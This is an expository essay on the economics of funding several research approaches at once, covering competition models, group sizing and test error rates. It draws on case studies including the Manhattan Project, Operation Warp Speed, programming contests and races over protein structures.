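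In *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) examine what happens when a field suddenly becomes more valuable. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment is worth 6. Whichever comes second is worth half what it would be worth alone, because the first has already met part of the need. Society gets 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the treatment does.

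Suppose the treatment is twice as quick to invent as the vaccine, and delay doesn't reduce the value of either. If two companies both work on the vaccine first, each earns 6.5 on average, and one that switched to the treatment would earn 6.2. With four companies, each earns 3.25 by working on the vaccine, and one that switched would earn 3.35. It is then an equilibrium for all four to work on the treatment first, which gives society 11 instead of 13. A company in a crowded race is unlikely to be the one that invents the vaccine, so it has more reason to pursue the quicker invention. Higher rewards attract more companies, which can speed up research while pushing it in the wrong direction. Research can go in the wrong direction even with the right number of companies.

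Bryan and colleagues then estimated the size of the effect in Covid-19 research from January to June 2020, mostly before governments began paying large subsidies for vaccines. They combined data on companies' earlier research with the projects that each company chose. They estimated that a planner would have had 74% more companies working on vaccines and 17% more working on new compounds. Of the 74% gap, 10.2% would have remained even if companies had earned the full social value of their inventions. Most of the gap therefore came from companies' inability to collect the value of a vaccine, and much less came from racing. Nobody observed the planner's choice, so the figures depend on the model being right about how companies choose.

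Their recommendations include commitments to buy a vaccine at a price based on its value before any treatment exists, subsidies for particular kinds of project, and permission for companies to do research together. They advise against buying out patents to correct the direction of research, because buyouts make every project in the field more profitable, which attracts more companies and worsens the race for quick results.

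## When does more variety stop helping?

In most of the models so far, markets produce too little variety. That result depends on the assumption about what a researcher earns when somebody else also succeeds. Economists who changed this assumption found that markets could produce as much variety as a planner would choose, or more. A planner can also spread research too thinly, for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

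### Tougher competition can spread firms out

In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have left the Defense Department with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. The Defense Department paid for most of the research, so the main worry was that two firms would try fewer approaches than three. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) presents a model that can be used to test whether they would.

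Several identical firms simultaneously choose which of many approaches to develop. Exactly one approach is right, each is equally likely to be it, and they differ only in cost. There are no patents, so every firm that developed the right approach gets the new technology. Firms without it can no longer compete.

Suppose there are three firms and ten approaches, each with a 10% chance of being the one that works. A firm that has the new technology alone earns 100, two firms that share it earn 40 each, and three earn 20 each. A firm without it earns nothing if a rival has it. If nobody finds it, all three firms earn 5 each from the old technology. Developing an approach that nobody else has chosen is then worth 10% of 95 (100 − 5), or 9.5. A second firm on the same approach would gain 10% of 40, or 4, and a third would gain 10% of 20, or 2. So all three firms develop the cheapest approaches,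 and fewer develop the more expensive ones.

The table shows what changes after a merger if two firms using the old technology would earn 10 each. In the last column, there are still three firms, but they earn half as much whenever more than one is in the market.

| Cost of the approach at which | Three firms | Two firms | Three firms, tougher competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms develop it | Below 2 | – | Below 1 |
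| Two firms develop it | 2 to 4 | Below 4 | 1 to 2 |
| One firm develops it | 4 to 9.5 | 4 to 9 | 2 to 9.75 |
| Nobody develops it | Above 9.5 | Above 9 | Above 9.75 |

Letina proves that these effects hold generally. A merger reduces variety and duplication or leaves them unchanged. Tougher competition raises variety and reduces duplication, because a firm that earns little from the old technology gains more by replacing it, and a firm that would earn little from a shared success has more reason to look for its own approach. But a merger that makes the firms more efficient can raise variety.

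Competitive markets can still try too few approaches. Letina finds that this always happens in a large class of markets where firms sell identical products and look for ways to make them more cheaply. He recommends subsidies for approaches that are expensive to develop and would pay off well. Some of the duplication is useful, because two firms with the same new technology compete and charge lower prices.

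### Firms that run several projects themselves

Dasgupta and Maskin assumed that each research unit runs one project. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, let each firm run as many as it likes. In their model, two successful firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so a project adds to a firm's profit only if every other project fails, including the firm's own. Each firm therefore follows the single funder's rule for adding approaches, using the profit from a sole success in place of V.

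Suppose each project has a 10% chance of success and a sole success earns a firm 50 times the cost of a project. The market stops at 16 projects, whether one firm runs all of them or 16 firms run one each. If the discovery is worth 100 times the cost to society, a planner would run 22, raising the chance of success from 81% to 90%. But Sah and Stiglitz show that the market can settle on the best set of projects for the money it spends, even when the projects' results are correlated. Under price competition, a firm profits only from a success that no other firm has, and that reward would correct the crowding in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

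Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, show how much this depends on price competition. In one case, the firms agree on a price, divide the sales equally, and can't license discoveries to one another. A firm then benefits from its own success whether or not the others succeed, but only on its own share of the sales. The next table applies their equations to a discovery that would save 100c if the whole industry used it, where c is the cost of a project with a 10% chance of success.

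| Firms | Projects in all | Chance that at least one works | Chance that any one firm succeeds | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 90% | 90% | 68c |
| 2 | 32 | 97% | 81% | 49c |
| 4 | 36 | 98% | 61% | 25c |

Here, more firms try more projects, but the industry is worse off because each discovery stays with the firm that made it. Judging by the number of projects, or even by the chance that at least one succeeds, would wrongly suggest that the industry is better off.

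Farrell and colleagues also describe firms that diversify to keep a rival out. Two firms can each work on two paths, A and B, and either path would cut production costs by the same amount. The first firm to succeed on a path gets a patent on it, but the other firm can still patent the other path. If only one firm has a patent, it earns a monopoly profit. If each firm has one, they share the market and together earn less than a monopolist would.

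A firm that has patented one way to make a saving, A, may research a second way, B, to keep a rival from patenting it. Suppose a monopoly earns 100 and each of two competitors earns 30. If the firm leaves B alone, its rival has a 50% chance of patenting B, so the firm earns 65 on average. If the firm also works on B, the rival's chance falls to 25% and the firm earns 82.5 on average. The firm would pay up to 17.5 for this work, although a second way to make the same saving has no value to society. It may do the work even when research is more productive if everyone concentrates on one path. A firm can also take on extra paths to bid up the pay of scarce researchers whom its rivals need.

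Before anyone has succeeded, work on B is also useful insurance. Only the extra effort meant to block the rival is excessive, and it arises only when patents can exclude others from a whole path. The motive to block disappears where success doesn't exclude anyone, as with trade secrets.

### Too little risk, or too much

Variety also depends on whether anybody takes on projects that are unlikely to succeed. *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral 1994) finds that competing firms take too little risk, contrary to much of the earlier theory. Cabral's explanation is that a firm's gain from a discovery exceeds society's by more when rivals are more likely to make the same discovery, as they are when the project is low-risk.

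Suppose two researchers each choose between two problems. Each has a 50% chance of solving the safe problem, which is worth 10, and a 10% chance of solving the risky one, which is worth 36. If both solve the same problem, they share its value. When both work on the safe problem, each earns 3.75 on average but adds only 2.5 to what the other would have achieved alone. The remaining 1.25 is taken from the other's expected earnings. If both worked on the risky problem, that transfer would be only 0.18. Either researcher would earn 3.6 by moving alone to the risky problem, which is less than 3.75, so both stay on the safe one. Together they produce 7.5 on average, compared with 8.6 if one of them had moved.

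De Meza and Klette found the opposite for patent races. In a race, only the earliest discovery date counts, so a firm gains from a wide spread of possible dates even if the average is no better. In Cabral's account, the risky project is less likely to lead to any discovery.

Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, analyse another contest that rewards risk. Scientists compete for a limited number of equal prizes, such as faculty jobs. Each picks a project by its chance of success. The less likely a project is to work, the more impressive its result, and the most impressive results win the prizes. If there are more successes than prizes, a scientist who picks a slightly riskier project than everyone else is certain of a prize if it works. In a very large field, scientists therefore move to riskier projects until the chance of success equals the ratio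 of prizes to scientists. With one prize for every ten scientists, everybody picks a project with a 10% chance of success.

The contest rewards risky results for ranking higher, regardless of how much more valuable they are. Suppose a risky project has a 10% chance of a result worth 3, and a safer one has a 50% chance of a result worth 1. A hundred scientists would produce 30 on average with the risky projects and 50 with the safer ones, so the contest lowers total output. If the risky result is worth 8, the risky projects produce 80 on average and the contest helps. Gross and Bergstrom think the contest may usefully offset other incentives that make scientists cautious.

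The contest also affects how much scientists differ. In a small field, some play safe and hope that their rivals fail. In a large field, playing safe almost never works, so everyone takes about the same risk. Variety can return if scientists have the option of publishing in an ordinary journal instead. Suppose an elite journal has room for a quarter of a large field, and a paper there is worth twice as much as one in an ordinary journal. Half of the scientists then choose projects with a 50% chance of success, and the other half choose projects that are certain to work. If the elite paper is worth five times as much, they all choose projects with a 25% chance. So a bigger prize can make the field both riskier and more uniform.

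Races in which one firm is already ahead can also produce a mix of safe and risky research. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the firm behind chooses a risky one. In Kwon's (2010) *R&D Portfolio and Market Structure*, firms competing for several patents do too little risky research and too little basic research, but they shift from basic to risky research as competition gets tougher.

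*The Effect of Competition on R&D Portfolio Investments* (Zschocke, Mantin and Jewkes, 2012) models firms that divide a budget between a mature market and an emerging one. The mature market gives high returns on small investments but is soon saturated, while the emerging market keeps rewarding large ones. Each firm's share of a market's returns is proportional to its spending there. With the returns in the paper's example and a total budget of 10, the equations imply that a single firm would put about 5% of its budget into the mature market, while two rivals with 5 each would put in about 19%. The rivals invest more there because each gains partly by taking market share from the other, and their combined returns are about 3% lower than the single firm's.

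These disagreements come mostly from how the models assume rivals are rewarded. Rivals take less risk when they divide what they find in proportion to effort or luck, and more when only the top-ranked or earliest result is rewarded.

### How many people does an approach need?

A funder that hires ten people has to decide how to group them. Suppose one person working on an approach has a 2% chance of success, a group of five has a 30% chance and a group of ten has a 40% chance, and that groups succeed independently.

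| How the ten people are divided | Chance that at least one group succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten approaches, one person each | 18% |
| One group of five, and five people on their own | 37% |
| Two groups of five | 51% |
| One group of ten | 40% |

Spreading ten people across ten approaches gives the most variety but the worst odds of success, because one person is too few to make progress on an approach. Ten people on the same approach, however, get in one another's way or run out of useful things to do.

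A group of n people with chance p multiplies the chance that everyone fails by 1 − p. With a fixed number of people, the best group size is therefore the one with the largest value of

−ln(1 − p) / n.

This is 0.020 for one person, 0.071 for five and 0.051 for ten. Sah and Stiglitz derive an equivalent condition, with each project's fixed cost added to the effort spent on it. The condition does not depend on the size of the prize, so if the prize grows, a funder should start more groups of the same size rather than larger groups. If each person costs 1, it is worth funding six groups of five when a success is worth 100, seven when it is worth 200 and nine when it is worth 400.

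Sometimes a single group is best. Farrell and colleagues show that a firm should run only one project if each addition to the effort on it removes a larger share of the remaining chance of failure than the addition before. In the example, this would hold if a group of five had only a 15% chance of success. The chance that at least one of two such groups succeeded would then be 28%, compared with 40% for the group of ten. The same would be true of a field with the critical-mass problem that Kortum suspected in battery research.

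Small groups are also less attractive when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose, with the original numbers, that both groups of five depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. Each group still has a 30% chance of success on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 51% to 42%, only slightly better than one group of ten. If the assumption has less than a 45% chance of being true, the group of ten is better.

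Budget size matters for the same reason. In Zschocke and colleagues' example, a single firm with a budget of 0.1 would put about 31% of it into the mature market, compared with 13% for a budget of 1 and 5% for a budget of 10. Small funders who all avoid an expensive approach may each be choosing sensibly, but the approach goes unfunded unless they pool their money.

### When a solution needs several parts

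So far, one success has been enough, but many problems need several things to work together, as an electric car needs both a motor and a battery. Suppose a solution needs two parts, and each of four teams has a 30% chance of solving the part it works on. With two teams on each part, the chance of solving a given part is 51%, and the chance of solving both is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. With three teams on one part and one on the other, the chance of solving both is 0.657 × 0.3, or 20%. If all four worked on the same part, the solution would never be complete. If each team instead attempted a whole solution with a 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 76% of the time.

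An extra team on one part is useful only if somebody solves the other part, so the next team should go wherever it raises a part's chance of success by the largest proportion, which is usually the harder part. If each team has an 80% chance on the easy part and a 10% chance on the hard part, the best plan for four teams is to put one on the easy part and three on the hard one, which gives a 22% chance of solving both. Putting three on the easy part and one on the hard one gives 10%.

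Competing firms may well choose the reverse. *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects* analyses firms that need one another's patented parts. A firm with a patent on any necessary part can demand payment from whoever develops the rest, so too many firms work on the easier part, rushing to patent it first.

When a project has two parts that must both succeed, and a funder pays for them one at a time, it is cheaper to start with the harder part. Suppose each attempt costs 1, and the parts have a 10% and an 80% chance of success. A funder who continues only after a success spends 1.1 on average when starting with the hard part and 1.8 when starting with the easy one. The chance of finishing both is 8% either way.

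Correlation also has a different effect here. Teams on rival approaches to one part should not share a weakness, but it helps if approaches to different parts succeed together. Take four teams again, two on each part, each with a 30% chance of success, and suppose any solution to one part fits any solution to the other. Each team's approach relies on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. The team has a 60% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false.

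| Which teams share an assumption | Chance that both parts are solved |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The two teams on the same part | 18% |
| One team from each part, in two pairs | 36% |
| All four | 35% |

Four teams with one assumption in common do better than four independent ones, and adding a rival assumption raises their chance by less than one point. A funder who applied the advice for substitutes, and looked for teams with nothing in common, would lose about nine points. (Layered defences in AI alignment are a different arrangement, in which the layers are supposed to back one another up.)

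### When nobody can be sure what worked

A funder also has to recognise a success. Suppose there are ten independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. With a perfect test, the funder finds a working approach 65% of the time. Now suppose the test passes every approach that works but also 20% of those that don't, and the funder picks one at random from those that pass. The funder then ends up with a working approach about 34% of the time.

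An approach passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, and an approach that passes works with probability 0.1/0.28, or about 36%. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is 96%, so the funder ends up with a working approach 34% of the time. Adding approaches only makes it more likely that at least one passes, so the funder's chance of ending up with a working approach can never rise above 36%.

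| Share of failures that pass the test | 5 approaches | 10 approaches | 20 approaches | No limit on approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| 5% | 37% | 55% | 66% | 69% |
| 10% | 34% | 46% | 52% | 53% |
| 20% | 29% | 34% | 36% | 36% |

With ten approaches and a test that has a 20% error rate, doubling the number of approaches adds less than two percentage points, while halving the error rate adds about twelve. Five approaches with a 10% error rate do as well as ten with a 20% error rate.

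Repeating the test can help, but a second round adds nothing if it is wrong about the same approaches as the first. If the second test is independent and has the same error rate, 4% of the approaches that don't work would pass both tests, and the funder with ten approaches would have a 56% chance of ending up with one that works.

More paths can even do harm if acting on a false success does enough damage. The funder picks a failure 18% of the time with one approach and 62% of the time with ten. A pick that has passed the test is wrong 64% of the time, so if a wrong pick does more than about 0.56 times as much damage as a right one does good, the funder is better off using none of them, and the portfolio is worth nothing until the test improves.

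Farrell and colleagues study errors made earlier, when a firm decides which projects to start. In their model, some proposals are good and the rest can never succeed. Reviewers check each proposal one after another, and any one of them can reject it. Better selection always raises the chance that at least one project succeeds, but it may raise or lower the number of projects.

In their example, 20% of the proposals are good. A reviewer approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Each project costs 5, a good project has a 10% chance of success, and a success is worth 300. One review raises the share of good projects from 20% to 27%, two raise it to 36% and three to 46%. If a review costs 0.8, two reviews cost 5.8 per approved project, more than the research itself, because the firm also pays to review the proposals it rejects. With three or more reviews, research is no longer worth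 doing. A cheap review that is slightly better than chance can be worth having, but repeating it soon costs more than the extra accuracy is worth.

### Working out which case applies

A funder can start by asking what it would do with a second success. If it wouldn't use the second result, the approaches are substitutes, and it should look for ones that don't share a weakness. If the first success is useless without the second, the approaches are parts of one solution, and the funder should assign most teams to whichever part is holding up the rest. If the second success would be valuable in its own right, the returns add up, as they do for an investor.

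When researchers choose their own projects, the funder needs to know what the runner-up gets, who can use the result, and whether a success on one path blocks other people from pursuing it. If the runner-up gets almost nothing, the field is more likely to be short of money than of variety. A field where firms patent whole paths may already have more paths than it needs.

A funder can choose group sizes without knowing the exact chance of success for every size. In the example with ten people, a funder who knows that five people have a 30% chance should split them into two groups unless ten working together would have more than a 51% chance. People working alone would need about a 7% chance each to do as well as the two groups. Past projects in the field may show whether the true chances are anywhere near these thresholds, even if they can't supply exact figures.

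The error rate of a test is the easiest of these to measure, because a funder can run the test on approaches that are already known to have failed. If 10 of 50 failed approaches pass, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%. If each new approach has a 10% chance of working, the ceiling on the chance of success is then somewhere between 25% and 50%. A funder can use even this rough estimate to decide whether to spend more on another approach or on a better test. The estimate is too optimistic if new approaches fail in ways the old ones did not.

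## What have real research programmes and experiments shown?

The US government funded several approaches at once in the wartime race for an atomic bomb and in the search for Covid-19 vaccines. Both efforts succeeded, and advocates of parallel research often cite them. Neither had a comparison group, so smaller studies of contests, patents and scientists' choices provide better evidence on particular predictions.

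### Five routes to an atomic bomb

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. The other was plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can produce. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote the official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, and the government released it in 1945. It describes a memorandum of May 1942 by James Conant, the chemist who advised on the choice of methods. Conant listed five:

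- separating uranium-235 with centrifuges;
- separating it by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a very fine barrier;
- separating it with electromagnets;
- making plutonium in a reactor that uses graphite;
- making plutonium in a reactor that uses heavy water.

He thought all five were about equally likely to succeed. Taking them all to production would cost about $500 million, or $100 million each.

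Conant's main worry was time. He expected the methods to finish as much as six months or a year apart because of delays that nobody could foresee. In a passage quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), he warned that anyone who dropped two or three of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". If each method were equally likely to finish at any point in the same twelve months, a single method would take six months on average, the fastest of two would take four, the fastest of three would take three, and the fastest of five would take two. Running three methods instead of one would therefore save three months, while adding a fifth method to four would save only about twelve days. Conant thought a delay of three months might be fatal if Germany was ahead.

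Hershberg reports in *Conant & the Bomb* that Conant also feared "disheartened and discontented people" would complain publicly if he rejected their projects. In Hershberg's view, Conant recommended continuing with all the methods because he despaired of getting the scientists to agree. A wide portfolio can therefore be a way to avoid a difficult choice as well as a sensible hedge.

In this case the scientists' rankings were too unstable to rely on. The table draws on Scherer's account and on the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

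| Date | Favoured way to make the material | Reason or event |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge | Early assessments |
| March 1942 | Electromagnetic separation | It had produced enriched samples |
| May 1942 | None | Conant rated the five methods about equal |
| Autumn 1942 | Electromagnetic separation | Centrifuge parts kept failing, and the project dropped the method in November |
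| December 1942 | Gaseous diffusion | Reviewers doubted that the electromagnetic plant could produce enough |

Gaseous diffusion went from joint favourite to a lower priority and back to first place within a year. In autumn 1942 the scientists' executive committee considered backing only the electromagnetic method, but Conant persuaded it not to. By spring 1944 the electromagnetic plant was months late and producing much less than planned. Gaseous diffusion was also in trouble because nobody had yet made a satisfactory barrier.

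Scherer writes that the government began with five approaches and took four into production. But only three of Conant's five reached production during the war: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the graphite reactor. Heavy water remained a reserve. Scherer's fourth was apparently thermal diffusion, which the project's leaders had rejected at the start and added in 1944. They dropped the centrifuge, which later became the method that poorer countries preferred.

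### A back-up design and a change of plan

The project also worked on two main bomb designs. The gun design fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The implosion design uses explosives to squeeze a core until it is dense enough to explode. The scientists expected the gun to work with either material, so they gave it priority and assigned a small group to implosion as a back-up. Most of the early work went into a plutonium gun, because a gun that worked with plutonium would need only minor changes to work with uranium.

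In April 1944, the first plutonium from a reactor arrived at the bomb laboratory. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of the earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would start its chain reaction too soon and fizzle. By July the leaders had concluded that the plutonium gun would never work. They now had no working design for a plutonium bomb, and too little uranium-235 to use in the gun design. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, took two weeks to move most of its resources to implosion. The team successfully tested an implosion bomb in July 1945.

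The small back-up group was probably the best-value part of the portfolio. It cost little beside the production plants, and by 1944 the scientists had learned enough from it to know what to try next. A funder that had paid only for the preferred design would have had to start almost from nothing. The plutonium and uranium guns, by contrast, both depended on a gun bringing the pieces together fast enough, which it could not do with plutonium.

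The leaders also stopped treating the uranium methods as rivals. In June 1944, Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. The National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* describes the final sequence, in which uranium went from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion and then to the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle argues that the literature on parallel projects had overlooked the possibility of combining approaches. Most of the models assume that the funder knows at the start which approaches exist and whether they are substitutes. Here the methods began as substitutes but were later combined, and thermal diffusion wasn't on the original list.

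The bomb project was also much more expensive than the cases Klein and Nelson had in mind, where early tests were cheap compared with the finished system. It skipped the pilot-plant stage for its main methods and built full-size factories before the research was finished. In total it spent about $2.2 billion, including on new towns and university research. That could make sense only because the potential payoff seemed enormous. Conant said that if the bomb would decide the war, there was almost no limit to what the country should spend on it, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how effective it would be.

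### Six vaccine candidates

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, began in 2020. The Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) lists six candidates based on three technologies. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus as a carrier, and Novavax and Sanofi used a protein from the coronavirus. The government had committed at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* mentions a seventh funded candidate, from Merck and the non-profit IAVI.

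By the end of March 2021, US regulators had authorised the vaccines from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen. They authorised Novavax's in 2022. They never authorised AstraZeneca's, although many other countries used it.

Choosing two candidates from each of the three technologies limits the damage if one technology fails. Suppose all six candidates had reached the final stage of trials, and each had the 22% overall chance of success that Ahuja and colleagues gave an RNA vaccine at that stage.

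| Portfolio of six vaccines | Average number of successes | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All on one technology | 1.3 | 43% |
| Two on each of three technologies | 1.3 | 66% |
| Six fully independent candidates | 1.3 | 77% |

Spreading the six candidates over three technologies gains 23 of the 34 percentage points between the worst and best rows. It can't gain the other 11 because all six vaccines target the same virus and the two on each technology share some risks.

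Ahuja and colleagues recommended a large set of vaccines, including some at an early stage. The best number varied by country, because richer countries gain more from ending a pandemic sooner. In their model, rich countries should buy more doses per person from a larger set of candidates, and poorer countries should back only those most likely to succeed. They also found that governments had spent too little on factories. Vaccine companies normally wait for trial results before they expand production. If a government pays for factories during the trials, some of the factories will be useless, but any vaccine that succeeds will arrive months earlier.

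The next table gives their estimates. A course is the full set of doses for one person, and the capacity figures count only vaccines that regulators approved.

| Factory capacity paid for before approval | Courses a year (billions) | Benefit compared with waiting ($ billion) | Vaccination complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, actual | 0.45 | 390 | July 2021 |
| US, recommended | 1.05 | 557 | March 2021 |
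| World, actual | 3.75 | 1,606 | June 2022 |
| World, recommended | 7.12 | 2,749 | October 2021 |

On these figures, the actual US capacity was worth about $870 per course of annual capacity. The extra capacity they recommended would have been worth less, about $280 per course, but still much more than the $30 or so that companies could expect to earn from a course. In a companion study, they estimated that raising the world's capacity from two to three billion courses a year would be worth $1.75 trillion to society and bring the companies about $30 billion in revenue. Companies left to themselves would therefore have built far too little. This agrees with the estimate by Bryan and colleagues that firms' inability to collect the value of a vaccine distorted Covid-19 research more than racing did.

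Their work also shows that the method of payment affects how much variety a funder can afford. For illustration, suppose two companies would each need 10 to build a factory, and one has a 50% chance of success and the other 20%. If the government pays only for successful vaccines and can't tell the companies apart, it has to offer 50 for the weaker one to break even. It then pays an average of 25 to the stronger company and 10 to the weaker one, or 35 in total. Paying for both factories directly would cost 20. Ahuja and colleagues recommended covering most of the cost directly and adding a payment for success, because a company that risks nothing has little reason to hurry.

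### What two successes can't show

The vaccines did better than expected. On the odds in the illustration, there was only about a 17% chance that three or more of the six would succeed. Ahuja and colleagues suggested that they had either been lucky or misjudged the odds and the correlation. One programme can't settle which explanation is right. If each technology, and each subcategory within it, had had a 90% chance of being sound, instead of 60% and 80%, the chance of three or more successes would have been 42%. Someone who had thought the two sets of odds equally likely before seeing the result should afterwards put the chance that the optimistic set was right at only about 72%.

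The result also doesn't show that the variety was necessary. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledged that diversification turned out not to be critical, although nobody could have known that in advance. The US government agreed only to buy Pfizer's vaccine if it worked, and Pfizer built its factories at its own risk. Its vaccine might have succeeded without Operation Warp Speed, though possibly with smaller supplies.

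The same problem affects the evidence from the Manhattan Project, because there was no comparable project that pursued only one route to the fissile material. The Americans' plans for 1944 suggest that a narrower project would have finished later, but its leaders might also have solved the remaining route's problems sooner with the money and engineers that went to the others. Conant and two other officials warned in June 1942 that the programme could not go ahead quickly without competing with other war work for scientists and scarce materials.

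Famous examples are also a biased sample. Scherer lists several more, such as Thomas Edison trying 1,600 materials for lamp filaments and DuPont making 81 compounds in its search for nylon and taking five of them further. He thinks such cases are not unusual but notes there is no systematic evidence on how widely researchers use parallel paths. If half of all large projects used them and did no better than the rest, half of the famous successes would still be parallel projects. Learning whether the strategy works requires comparing groups that differ in how many people or approaches they include, or in the rules they work under.

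### More competitors in software contests

Online programming contests allow that comparison, because many people attempt the same problem and a computer scores the results. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 software contests to see how results changed as the number of competitors grew.

Adding competitors had two opposing effects. Each competitor tried less hard, because the chance of winning was smaller, but an exceptionally good solution became more likely. The loss of effort mattered more for fairly predictable problems. For uncertain problems, such as those that drew on several fields of knowledge, the second effect was larger, so adding competitors improved the best result.

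To see how this can happen, suppose a typical entry is worth 10 points when five people compete and 8 points when fifteen do, and that luck then raises or lowers each score.

| How far luck can move a score | Best of 5 entries | Best of 15 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points either way | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Up to 20 points either way | 23.3 | 25.5 |

This supports the rule that uncertainty makes extra approaches more valuable, and Scherer's guess that people work hardest when they have few rivals. None of the basic models for a single funder includes the effect of rivals on effort, because they assume that adding an approach leaves the others' chances unchanged. A funder who pays teams a salary rather than a prize may avoid much of this problem.

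The contest data include the number of competitors, though, not how different their methods were. Fifteen people who all use the standard technique have far fewer than fifteen independent chances of success. Extra entries helped on uncertain problems, which suggests that the competitors' methods or luck did differ, though not necessarily as much as a planner would want.

### Sharing work before it is finished

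Boudreau and Lakhani tested whether sharing solutions affects variety in a later field experiment, *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015). Participants in a two-week online contest tried to write a better program for a problem in computational biology. Some could see the others' solutions during the contest, and the rest could see them only at the end.

Sharing during the contest helped people improve existing solutions. It also reduced experimentation and weakened the incentive to produce something new, since rivals could copy it. Participants who could see the leading solutions concentrated on a narrower range of techniques. The researchers assigned the rules at random, so the difference probably came from the rules rather than from differences between the participants.

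Disclosure can prevent the waste that Akcigit and Liu describe, in which firms repeat one another's failures because nobody reveals them, but it may also lead everyone to follow whoever is ahead. Which effect matters more depends on the problem. In this contest the software scored every solution, so participants could see that the leading approach was good and improve it. Lakhani and colleagues reported in 2013 that a contest on the same kind of problem produced more than 600 submissions using 89 approaches, 30 of which beat the standard program. When good solutions are that common, a narrower search does little harm.

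Sharing would do more harm if the leading approach rested on a doubtful assumption. If sharing led everyone to depend on an assumption with a 50% chance of being true, no amount of improvement could raise the chance of success above 50%. With ten independent approaches that each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 65%.

A funder can get some of both benefits by keeping teams apart at first and letting them share later. The funder would then have several lines of work to compare before everyone saw which was ahead.

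### Easier access to engineered mice

Openness had a different effect in a study of laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont held the rights to two important techniques for engineering mice, one of which produced animals prone to cancer. Scientists complained about DuPont's conditions for using them. In the late 1990s, agreements between DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the mice much easier for academics to use.

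Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used these agreements as a natural experiment in *Of Mice and Academics*. They linked particular mice to the papers that first described them, then compared later research using the affected mice with research using engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. The comparison would remove the effect of anything that increased research on both kinds of mice, such as a larger NIH budget.

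After the agreements, research on the affected mice rose significantly more. Much of the increase came from new lines of research, so the patent restrictions had reduced the variety of research as well as the amount. This fits the concern, which Farrell and colleagues analysed for rival companies, that a firm with rights over a research path can exclude others from it.

This result is consistent with the programming experiment because the programmers and the biologists got access to different things. The programmers saw their rivals' answers to a problem they were all trying to solve, and an early answer to a shared problem tends to draw people towards it. The biologists got a tool that can support many lines of research, and they were free to choose their own problems. Neither study calculated how much variety would have been best.

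### The most promising proteins

Economists have also measured how competition affects scientists' work after they choose a target. The earlier work on scooped papers compared the winners and losers of races, whereas *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examined which targets attracted races. It used the same public archive of protein structures, because the archive records when teams worked on identical proteins and how good each structure was.

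In Hill and Stein's model, scientists know in advance which projects are likely to attract attention, and more of them try to enter those projects. A team that works longer does better science but runs a greater risk that somebody else will publish first. Hill and Stein therefore predicted that teams would rush the most important projects and do them less well.

To test this, they needed a measure of a project's potential that didn't depend on how it turned out, so they predicted each structure's eventual citations from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured quality with technical indicators, including the resolution of the experiment, that reflect how well the work was done and not how interesting the protein is.

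They then compared projects near the top of the range of potential, at the 90th percentile, with projects near the bottom, at the 10th:

- The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of 60%. This implies a rise from about 7% to about 11%.
- Teams finished them more than two months faster.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, because important proteins may also be harder to work on, and the results barely changed. They also looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and who care less about being first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everybody else's. If difficulty explained the pattern, quality should have fallen as steeply with rising potential in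 these groups as elsewhere, but it fell less.

A survey experiment randomly varied how promising or competitive a project seemed. Researchers from several fields expected more competition for the promising projects. They also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if competition was strong. The projects were imaginary, but the answers agree with the evidence from the archive.

Later teams usually repeated the work and improved it, so the long-run loss of quality was small and the waste was in the repetition. Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, equivalent to 19,000 to 55,000 repeated structures at an estimated $120,000 each. With other assumptions about cost, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

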